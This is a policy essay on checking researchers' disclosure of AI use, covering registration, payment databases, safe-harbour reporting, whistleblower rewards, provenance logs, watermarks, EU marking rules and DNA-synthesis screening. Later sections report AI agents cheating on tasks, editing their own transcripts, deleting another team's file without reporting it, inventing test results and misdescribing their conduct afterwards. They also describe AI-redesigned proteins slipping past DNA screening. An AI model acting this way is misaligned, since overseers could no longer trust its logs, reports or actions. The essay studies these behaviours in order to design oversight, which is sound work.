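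Journal editors in 2005 could enforce clinical trial registration much more easily than the FDA could, because researchers had to submit their papers and an editor could return any that lacked a registration number. Many AI rules put the enforcer in the FDA's position, because they apply only to AI use that is "substantial" or material, and someone has to establish that the use qualifies before imposing a penalty. Listing the tasks that require disclosure would save much of that work. Sending a specific question to every author whose disclosure statement is missing would take very little effort and should come well before any fine.

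### Checking doctors' disclosures against companies' reports

Medical journals have long asked authors to declare payments from drug and device companies, but for most of that time only the author and the company knew whether the declaration was complete. The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 changed this by requiring the companies to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals. Since 2014 the government has published these reports in a searchable database, Open Payments, which now covers more than $12 billion a year in fees, meals, royalties, research funding and other benefits. Doctors get 45 days to dispute an entry before it appears.

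Anyone can compare a paper's declarations with the database, and researchers who have done so found many omissions. Kasra Ziai and colleagues (2018) studied the 100 doctors who received the most money from ten makers of surgical and medical devices in 2015. These doctors declared a conflict in only 84 (37%) of the 225 papers to which the payments were relevant. Cole Wayant and colleagues (2018) studied cancer drug trials and found that about a third of 344 oncologists had not fully disclosed payments from the company sponsoring the trial.

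The two rates differ partly because Ziai's team chose the highest-paid doctors and Wayant's did not. Neither rate measures dishonesty directly, since a payment can be missing from a paper for innocent reasons. In *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (2009), Kanu Okike and colleagues compared the disclosures of surgeons presenting at a large conference with payments that five makers of artificial hips and knees had published under settlements with prosecutors. The surgeons had disclosed 71% of their payments, including 79% of those directly related to their talk and 50% of those indirectly related. When asked why they had left a payment out, 39% of the surgeons who replied said it was unrelated to their topic, and 14% said they had misunderstood the rules.

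A mismatch can still have serious consequences. In September 2018, *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had failed to disclose any industry ties in about 60% of the nearly 180 papers he had published since 2013. Open Payments showed that companies had paid him nearly $3.5 million over roughly the same period. He resigned within days of the report.

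It is much less clear that the database has made authors more candid in general. Most companies' payments were private before 2013, so researchers have no earlier disclosure rate to compare with. Ziai and Wayant also found widespread omissions after the database had opened, when any reader could have caught them. Most journals do not search the database before publishing a paper, so an author who leaves out a payment usually risks being caught only by a curious reporter or a rival.

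For AI use, the nearest equivalent to the company's report is the model provider's log. A university that buys AI accounts for its staff could confirm to a journal that an author ran an agent on a project for three weeks. But a log is harder to interpret than a $50,000 payment, because a record of 176 tool calls doesn't show whether any of them affected the conclusion. Companies must also report payments or face fines under the Sunshine Act, whereas AI providers have promised many customers confidentiality. An author who wants to avoid a log can download a model and run it on a private computer. Journals could therefore use independent data to catch some false denials, but not to show that everyone else had been honest.

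### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 but got few reports, because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which has no power over pilots, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and return it. They remove identifying details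 before the report enters a public database.

If the FAA finds out about the mistake in some other way, a pilot who produces the strip will normally escape a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still put the violation on record. To qualify, the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and must not have had another violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct showing that the pilot isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

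NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at the start and now receives around 100,000 a year, about twenty times the original rate. Few disclosure systems have collected as many voluntary admissions of error as its total of about two million reports. The contrast with the FAA's own attempt in 1975 suggests that having a neutral body receive the reports made a difference. However, that evidence only compares one year with the next, and the programme was also becoming better known.

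The number of reports doesn't show what share of mistakes people report. Airlines forward reports from their own safety programmes, online forms have made filing easier, and several people may describe the same incident. A crew that thinks nobody noticed its mistake has less reason to file, because the immunity only helps people who might be caught. NASA warns against using the database to estimate how common a problem is.

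A separate NASA survey suggested how much might be missing. Between 2001 and 2004, interviewers telephoned thousands of pilots and asked about their recent flights. According to a 2007 Associated Press report, the answers implied at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as other government monitoring had shown. The National Research Council later found flaws in the survey and advised against using the published data to calculate rates, so the factor of two is uncertain.

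The threat of detection seems to encourage honest reporting. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that automatically recorded when aircraft came too close together. A 1987 study by Michal Tamuz found that reports to NASA about such incidents then increased. A safe harbour for undisclosed AI use would probably get few confessions from authors who see no chance of an audit.

It would also need a different design, because the aviation system is meant to teach the industry about hazards, not to correct a particular file. If the engineer with the compressed-air tank sent an anonymous report about the figure of 1,000 pressure cycles, other engineers might learn from it, but nobody would inspect the weld. The engineer should get leniency only after telling the inspectorate which tank is affected. NASA's system is better suited to near misses, such as when an agent invents a test result and somebody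 catches it before submission. Companies have little reason to publish these incidents, but other users of the same AI model would benefit from knowing about them.

### Paying people who report fraud

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and greatly strengthened it in 1986. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, a much lower standard than the specific intent to deceive that courts require for inequitable conduct in patent cases. An organisation found liable can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

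Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf. The court keeps the suit secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. A successful whistleblower receives between 15% and 25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case, and between 25% and 30% if it doesn't. The act also forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers.

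The Justice Department reported more than $2.9 billion in settlements and judgments for fiscal year 2024 and a record $6.8 billion for 2025, when whistleblowers also filed a record 1,297 suits. A few cases can dominate a year's total, and the 2025 figure included a $1.64 billion judgment against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that the company was appealing. Even a steady rise in recoveries would not prove that people had become more honest, since recoveries also go up when there is more fraud or when more lawyers look for clients.

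Two studies by economists come closer to measuring the effect of rewards. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in their sample of large healthcare companies, but 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is wide. Jetson Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied spending by Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, on the kinds of treatment at issue in major whistleblower cases. Spending fell after the suits, and he estimated that the savings were several times what the defendants paid. This is some of the best evidence that any of these methods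 deters people who haven't been caught, although it concerns medical bills and not scientific claims.

In research, the evidence consists of individual cases. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that a technician had fabricated data on the lungs of mice and that the university had used the data in applications and reports for 30 federal grants. Joseph Thomas, a former Duke analyst, brought the suit and received $33.75 million. The technician's work came under scrutiny only after Duke discovered that she had embezzled money, so colleagues had apparently missed the fabrication, or kept quiet about it, for years.

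In December 2025, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million over NIH-funded papers by its researchers that contained duplicated or misrepresented images. The whistleblower, Sholto David, is a biologist in Wales who looks for manipulated images in published papers and had never worked at Dana-Farber. His share was about $2.6 million. Rewards can evidently motivate outsiders too, if the evidence is visible in an institution's publications.

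Neither case involved AI, but a false statement about AI could in principle lead to a similar suit. If a university signed NIH's certification on AI use without asking its investigators, a whistleblower could argue that it had shown reckless disregard. The university would answer that the certification is too vague to breach knowingly, and that the agency would have funded the work anyway. The second argument could well succeed, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the act's materiality test is "demanding".

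More fundamentally, whistleblowing depends on witnesses. If someone fakes a series of mouse experiments in a busy laboratory, colleagues may notice that something is wrong, because such experiments involve animals and equipment. But a researcher working alone with an AI agent can produce a complete analysis without anyone else seeing how. The whistleblower clauses in recent AI laws can protect employees who speak up, but they do not help if no employee was in a position to know. Organisations that want such a check could require a second person to have access to the agent's logs.

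### How the methods compare

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they led people to report honestly, which is a harder test than whether they caught violators. Surprise inspections of drug factories plainly uncover more violations, but even they would not come first by this test. Unused fines come last because the evidence about them is good but mostly unfavourable.

| Method | Strength of evidence | What it needs in order to work |
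|---|---|---|
| Condition of access (trial registration) | Strong that researchers registered trials because of it, with peaks at the deadline in two countries. Weaker on whether they registered on time or told the truth about it. | A fact that the gatekeeper can look up, staff who do so, and few other outlets that will accept the work |
| Insider reports (False Claims Act) | Moderate. Rewards appear to bring out more reports, and suits appear to have reduced improper Medicare billing. Only individual cases in research. | Witnesses or visible evidence, federal money at stake, and a reward or protection that outweighs the risk to a career |
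| Independent data (Open Payments) | Strong that it exposes omissions, but weak that authors became more candid, because no earlier rate exists | A second party with a legal duty to report, and someone who routinely compares the two accounts |
| Safe harbour (Aviation Safety Reporting System) | Weak on completeness. It has drawn about two million reports, from an unknown number of incidents. | A recipient that people trust, clear exclusions, and a real chance that the mistake will come out anyway |
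| Fines that nobody imposes (trial results) | Good evidence of failure. Sponsors reported 41% of trials on time by 2019. | A rule whose coverage is obvious, and a regulator that is willing to collect |

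## Records that allow an AI disclosure to be checked

A provenance record made during the work is the nearest equivalent, for AI involvement, to a clinical trial's registration number. To serve as a check, it must contain enough to disprove a false disclosure, including results the author would prefer to leave out.

### What the record must hold

Suppose the engineer with the compressed-air tank wants to replace the assumed 1,000 pressure cycles with a measured figure. The tank's gauge stores a reading every minute, and the engineer asks an AI agent to count how often the tank filled and emptied in November. A short record of that analysis might look like this:

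| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The provider's exact identifier for the model |
| Instructions | "Count the pressure cycles in November's readings and estimate the yearly total." Later instructions are in the session log. |
| Data | 43,052 readings, with gaps on six days |
| Tools run | One Python script, run three times with different settings |
| Outputs discarded | Run 1: 312 cycles (counted small fluctuations). Run 2: 96 cycles (agent dropped the six days with gaps). |
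| Output kept | Run 3: 120 cycles, or 1,460 a year |
| Human changes | After run 1, the engineer told the agent to ignore swings below 1 megapascal. After run 2, the engineer restored the six days. |
| Reviewer and time | Engineer's name, 3 December 2026, 14:10. Counted two days by hand. Did not check the gauge. |
| Session log | File name, hash and time stamp |

The discarded runs matter as much as the final one. Run 2 would have given 1,168 cycles over a year instead of 1,460, and an engineer who wanted the weld to look safer could have stopped there without making the report look any less sound. The instructions also matter, because a request to "find a figure close to 1,000" would change how anyone read the answer.

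### Session logs, version history and time stamps

A session log contains the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the result of each action. It is the best evidence of what the agent tried and abandoned. A checker can see it only if the author keeps it and hands it over, or if an employer or AI provider supplies a copy. Its main weakness is that whoever holds the file can edit it. The agent should not be able to edit the log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts.

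Programs such as Git keep a version history by saving successive states of a file, each with a name and a time. This history could show that the script's threshold changed between run 1 and run 2. However, the times normally come from the author's own computer, and the author can rewrite the history. The dates are more credible if an outside host logs when it received each version. The history also covers only changes to files, so if the engineer typed in a chatbot's suggestion by hand, it would record the edit but not that the edit came from a chatbot.

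A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a completely different string. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a string that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. The engineer can send the hash of a log, without the log itself, to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and signs both. If an inspector later calculates the same hash from the log, the log existed by that date and nobody has changed it since. The inspector has to trust only the service's clock and signature.

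A matching hash does not show that the log is complete, because the calculation uses only the file the engineer chose to submit. If the engineer deleted run 2 on Tuesday and stamped the log on Wednesday, the hash would still match. It would also match if the engineer had used the agent in ten sessions and stamped the log of only one.

More frequent stamping helps if the logging program includes in each entry the hash of the previous entry and has the latest hash stamped every hour. Anyone who later removed run 2 would have to recalculate all the hashes after it, and the new hashes would not match the stamps. This still would not reveal a session on a private account, which would also be missing from the provider's list of the company's sessions.

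### Marks added by the AI provider

AI providers can also mark what their systems produce. A content credential is a digitally signed note in a file's metadata, written to an open standard called C2PA that camera makers also use. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU's criteria for signed metadata. A valid Claude credential on a chart shows that Claude made or processed the file. A file has a credential only if the provider attached one and every program that later handled the file preserved it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting, re-saving or taking a screenshot of a file can strip the credential. Text pasted from a chat window cannot carry one.

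A statistical watermark is part of the text itself. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words now determine that choice. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can test whether the words match it more often than they would by chance.

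A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each choice is between two words and ordinary text matches the key half the time. An ordinary passage with 200 such choices would match about 100 times. If a passage matches 130 times, a watermark is very likely, because chance would produce at least that many matches in fewer than one passage in 50,000. In a passage with 20 choices, the same rate gives 13 matches, and chance would produce at least that many about 13% of the time.

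Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved. It does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, or who the user was. The signal is weak in code and factual passages, where the model has little choice of words, and a complete rewrite removes it. United Nations University describes published research in which a rewriting method removed most of a watermark without changing the meaning. Checking for a watermark also requires the provider's help. In December 2026, Anthropic offered its detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need it to comply with EU law.

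In scientific work, the strength of a watermark depends little on how important the AI's contribution was. A paper translated by Claude is strongly watermarked because Claude chose every word. But when an AI does the analysis and a person writes the report, the text has no watermark, and detectors miss the AI's involvement too.

### What EU law requires

Providers add these marks largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires them to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and to make the marks detectable. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

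A second duty requires organisations and professionals who use AI to visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including public health and scientific developments.

The European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice in June to help companies comply. Providers that sign it promise to add signed, time-stamped metadata to files that can carry it, and to watermark text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The code encourages them to record the AI system's name and lets them add the model version, which would help trace a faulty model. The European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A journal currently has to query each provider's detector separately, but the code requires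 a shared way to direct such queries by 2 February 2027.

The marking duty misses most of what a reader of an engineering analysis needs to know. It exempts source code and short sequences of numbers, so neither the agent's script nor its figure of 1,000 cycles would need a mark. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) adds that an agent's intermediate steps need no mark if no human is meant to see them. It also warns that a mark does not show whether content is accurate, and that unmarked content may still come from an AI system.

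The labelling duty has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) require the reviewer to know the subject and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or giving cursory approval is not enough, and the exception lapses if an AI system changes the substance after sign-off. Academic peer review qualifies, so most journal articles will not need a label. A report sent privately to an inspectorate probably falls outside the duty, since the guidelines do not count professional correspondence or a consultant's compliance advice to a client as published text.

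According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the code would have required organisations to log the reviewer's name and the date of approval. The final version requires only a general account of the review process and states that they need not keep a record for each text. That is reasonable for a newspaper that publishes hundreds of items a day. For a hazard analysis or a toxicology summary, the draft's requirement was better, because an inspector who doubts that anyone reviewed the document needs a name and a date to start from.

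### When the signer does not know what the agent did

An engineer may sign a report without knowing how an agent reached its results. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek propose that agents draft disclosures, which could save a lot of time. But an agent's summary of its own work is also AI output, so someone has to check it against the log.

There is good evidence that agents sometimes take forbidden shortcuts and give unreliable accounts of them. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space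 deleted a file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

These rates come from test scenarios and may be higher or lower in real research. The large differences between models are still a reason to record the exact version, because a reviewer should check unsupervised work much more closely when it comes from a model that often cheats.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability and found that all five leading models cheated. Another AI model read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. It may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its results as minimum rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when researchers asked the models afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The Decoder describes a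 model that raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. Researchers could see this in the log, but the model's later answers would often have misled them.

Reading a whole log takes time, and spot checks can miss a decisive step. Contaldi's agent made 176 tool calls for one paper. If one call had contained a serious mistake, a random check of 20 would have had an 11% chance of finding it. A more efficient method is to search the log for every point where the agent excluded data, set a threshold or repeated an analysis, and have a person check those steps. Another AI model can help with the search, as one did for the AI Security Institute, provided it works from the original log rather than the agent's summary.

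Someone who has not read an agent's log can still sign an honest statement: "An agent chose the settings for this analysis. I read its summary but not its log." A disclosure rule should require that admission, because signers who only have to report what they know, as under US patent law, have a reason not to read the log.

### Keeping logs confidential

Companies have good reasons not to publish their logs. Discarded runs can show competitors which approaches failed, and instructions may contain patient data or unpublished inventions. A log also records how employees work, minute by minute. Storage is a smaller problem, since two million words of plain text take about 12 megabytes, although datasets can be far larger. The company still has to keep the log, because a hash is useless without the file it came from.

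Privacy protections make it risky to rely on the AI provider's records. The EU code contains no general commitment to keep users' prompts. Providers that log content to recognise it later must store only the output, give users control over it and delete it once it has served its purpose. These limits suit ordinary users, but scientists and engineers doing safety-critical work need to keep their own logs, just as drug factories keep audit trails.

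Escrow would let a company make its log available for checking without publishing it. The company would encrypt the log, deposit it with an independent holder and put its hash in the submission. The holder would release the log only after an agreed event, such as an accident, a credible allegation or selection for a random audit. An inspector could confirm that the log's hash matched the one in the submission. The log would survive even if the company closed or tried to destroy it. However, a holder with logs from many companies would attract thieves. If only the company kept the decryption key, a thief would get nothing useful, but the company could refuse to unlock the log. Giving the key to a second independent body instead would solve both problems at some extra cost.

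Inspection on demand takes less work, because the log stays with the company until someone asks to see it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how this can work. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had planned on two days but needed more time because they had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data. They returned a second time because OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out that the first set was incomplete. OpenAI could redact the published report, but METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

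OpenAI cooperated, but it also chose the dates that METR could investigate and supplied the transcripts. A company with something to hide could have supplied fewer transcripts. A regulator would therefore need the right to search the company's systems itself. It should also treat a disclosure as unsupported if the log is missing, because otherwise a company would benefit from deleting a damaging log.

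## Disclosure rules for AI contributions to biological research and DNA synthesis

Disclosure rules for biology must specify who receives each piece of information as well as what researchers must disclose, because a complete record of how an AI system designed a protein could help someone do harm. A company can usually let an inspector read an engineering log without endangering anyone.

### Where AI enters and who needs to know

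AI systems design proteins and, more recently, whole genomes. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. An institution's biosafety committee, which decides what precautions its laboratories must take, needs to know about AI-generated designs before anyone makes them. The committee normally judges a modified organism by what biologists know about its natural parent. An AI-designed protein may have no close natural relative, so the committee has to ask what the system designed it to do and whether anyone has tested it. The company that makes the DNA needs the same information in a shorter form.

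AI agents also plan experiments, and in an automated laboratory an agent can choose the next experiment based on the last result. A committee that has approved a plan needs to know whether an agent can change it without asking anyone. The funder needs to know too, because a change could turn the project into research the funder doesn't support.

A chatbot can also write the risk assessment. The committee and the funder's reviewers need to know whether it chose which risks to include, so that they can make their own list before reading the assessment, as reviewers would for a chemical plant's hazard analysis.

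DNA suppliers can also use AI in the software that screens orders. Its testers need to know how it works and which sequences it misses. The public should know that someone independent has tested the software, but publishing those sequences would help the people the screening is meant to stop.

### How suppliers screen orders

A laboratory orders DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA. The supplier's software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers checked every window of 200 nucleotides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). When the software finds a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. Some matches are harmless because dangerous microbes share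 many ordinary genes with safe ones. The framework let suppliers exempt sequences with no known risk.

This comparison works well for natural DNA because genes that do the same job often have similar sequences, but they don't have to. A gene encodes a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the protein's function depends mainly on that shape and on a few critical positions. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, and the chains of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in blood, fold almost identically although only about a quarter of their amino acids match. AI design tools can propose chains that evolution never produced but that should fold like natural ones. Software that looks for close matches to a list may miss them.

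*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software would still recognise proteins of concern after AI had redesigned them. Thousands of redesigned versions got through. The researchers then worked with suppliers to update the software. Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec, reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked.

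The update made a large difference, but it covered altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed to the harder problem of predicting which entirely new proteins might be harmful. No list of known dangerous proteins can include them, so suppliers have more reason to ask customers what a sequence is for.

Wittmann and colleagues published their question and overall results but restricted access to the sensitive data and code, which are sorted into tiers by how much harm they could do. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access. Researchers must identify themselves and explain how they intend to use the material, and IBBIS has experts review each request. Those it approves sign an agreement on how they will use the material. This lets other scientists check the work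 without everything being posted online.

### What American researchers must certify

In May 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (Executive Order 14292) set out to end federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent, such as a virus, more harmful. According to the legislation tracker LegisTrack, the order requires grant recipients to certify that they take no part in prohibited research abroad. It also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which rewards whistleblowers, and allows a ban of up to five years on federal life-science grants.

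Officials had 120 days under the order to replace a 2024 oversight policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, loses federal funding if it could also have serious consequences for society. If a project only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an independent government review body must examine it first.

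Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. The institution then certifies that the application is accurate and that the researcher has attested correctly. If work already under way may meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers say the rule doesn't apply to them.

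The size of that audit can decide whether lying pays. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer would cost a researcher a $1 million project, while being caught in a lie would cost $6 million, made up of that project and five years of other funding at $1 million a year. Lying then pays unless the chance of being caught is above one in six, or about 17%. If the body audits the full 25% and recognises four in five of the false answers it checks, the chance is 20%, which is just enough to deter lying. If it audits 10%, the chance falls to 8%. Funding agencies also review the attestations on proposals they are considering, which should raise these chances, but the policy sets no minimum for the audits.

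The policy also makes it harder for a university accused of a false certification to argue that the agency would have paid anyway. The new grant terms require recipients to confirm in advance that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Under *Escobar*, such a term is relevant to whether compliance is material, but not decisive.

None of these certifications requires researchers to disclose AI involvement. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is prohibited only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. That threshold is sensible for a funding ban, because a design can't infect anyone until someone makes the agent. But researchers who plan to make an agent don't have to disclose that an AI system designed it, that AI agents will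 run the experiments or that a chatbot wrote the risk assessment. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

NIH's separate rule against applications "substantially developed by AI" comes closer, but its purpose is to protect originality. It could even discourage disclosure, because a researcher who says that an AI system wrote the risk assessment in an application might be admitting to breaking the rule.

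Many scientists dislike the July policy for other reasons. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in doing such research safely and not risk prohibiting work that helps prevent disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Vague definitions are also a problem for disclosure, because they can lead a researcher to sign an incorrect attestation in good faith.

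### What DNA suppliers must check

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as voluntary guidance in 2010 and later became a condition of federal funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The May 2025 order left the 2024 framework in doubt. In June 2026, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included scientists, technologists, former officials, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

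The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use.

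The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This improves on the 2024 framework, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Violations can lead to the same five-year funding ban as under the July policy. The duties NTI describes concern the sequence and the customer, and do not include asking whether an AI system designed the order.

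王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays criticisms of the new US rules on synthetic DNA that scientists made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that buyers could get around the length threshold by splitting an order among suppliers, and expected a heavy workload for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover machines already in laboratories and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part.

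The largest gap in screening is privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federal grantees. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier and requires NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. A third bill, the *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025*, would only give the May 2025 order the force of law. All three bills will lapse in January 2027 if they haven't passed by then, so NTI is aiming for the next Congress.

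The UK government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Both focus on what is being ordered and who is ordering it, not on how the customer designed it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. If so, a US requirement to include a question about AI on order forms could spread the same way.

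### A rule for declarations, orders and publications

Existing forms could collect most of the missing information. Before the work starts, the lead researcher would add a declaration to the attestation that the July policy already requires. The declaration would be needed if AI will design a sequence that the laboratory intends to make, change experiments without a person's approval, or choose the content of a risk assessment. The researcher would name the model and version, describe what the design is meant to do, and state what people had and had not checked. Using AI to correct the application's grammar would not require a declaration. A later change in how AI is used, such as giving an agent control of the experiments, would require a new one.

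A DNA order would include less information. The customer would state the sequence's intended function, whether software designed or altered it, and which natural protein or organism, if any, the design started from. The order would also include the biosafety committee's approval number.

| Recipient | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | The full declaration, with access to the project's logs | Before the work and after any relevant change |
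| Funder | The signed declaration, and the logs if it audits the project | With the application |
| DNA supplier | Intended function, natural starting point and approval number | With each order |
| Readers | Model, version, tasks, the person responsible and a notice that some material is restricted | On publication |
| Independent custodian, such as IBBIS | Hazardous sequences, instructions and discarded designs, for release to vetted applicants | On publication |

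Nobody appears to have tried this combination, so the best available test is to apply it to invented projects.

Suppose first that a team has an AI system design an enzyme to break down plastic. The declaration takes a few minutes, the committee has few questions, and the supplier's software finds nothing of concern. The rule doesn't change the project, which is the right result in most cases.

A vaccine team asks an AI system to redesign a surface protein from a dangerous virus so that the vaccine keeps longer in storage. The new sequence may no longer match anything on the supplier's list. Because the order declares the original protein, the supplier can screen that too, see that it comes from a listed virus and ask the committee to confirm its approval. This check delays a legitimate team by perhaps a day. Without the declaration, the order might have gone through with no human review.

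In another laboratory, an agent runs experiments overnight and adds one that could widen the range of animals a virus infects. The July policy would require the researcher to stop and report this, but only once somebody noticed it. Had the researcher declared beforehand that the agent could change the plan, the committee could have required a person to approve each new experiment. Advance declaration is the most valuable part of the rule because it can prevent such an experiment, without relying on someone to find it in a log afterwards.

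The rule helps least when an AI system has written a poor risk assessment. Once AI use is declared, the committee knows to make its own list of risks, but if it is short of time or expertise, it may overlook the same risks the AI system missed. The July policy requires at least five members with relevant knowledge and no conflicts of interest, but this helps only if they actually make the list.

### Whether disclosure would spread dangerous information

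A careless disclosure rule could create the danger it is meant to reduce. If every paper had to include its full AI logs, some would contain hazardous designs, along with failed attempts that show what to avoid. The July policy covers this risk by including information hazards among the possible harmful consequences of research.

Most of the information recipients need is not dangerous. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning a model's name, who reviewed its work, or that nobody tested a prediction. Hazardous details can go to a custodian, as they did in the Wittmann study. The public notice that a restricted file exists should be brief, since it could attract attention. The custodian needs good security, as any holder of escrowed logs does.

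Information about screening needs similar care. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that include "strategic ambiguity", meaning that outsiders shouldn't be able to work out easily which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Another goal is for 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Secrecy makes that second goal harder to verify and could protect a supplier with poor software. NIST could publish that a screener had passed, tell the supplier what it missed, and withdraw certification if the supplier didn't fix the problem.

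### Whether malicious buyers would simply lie

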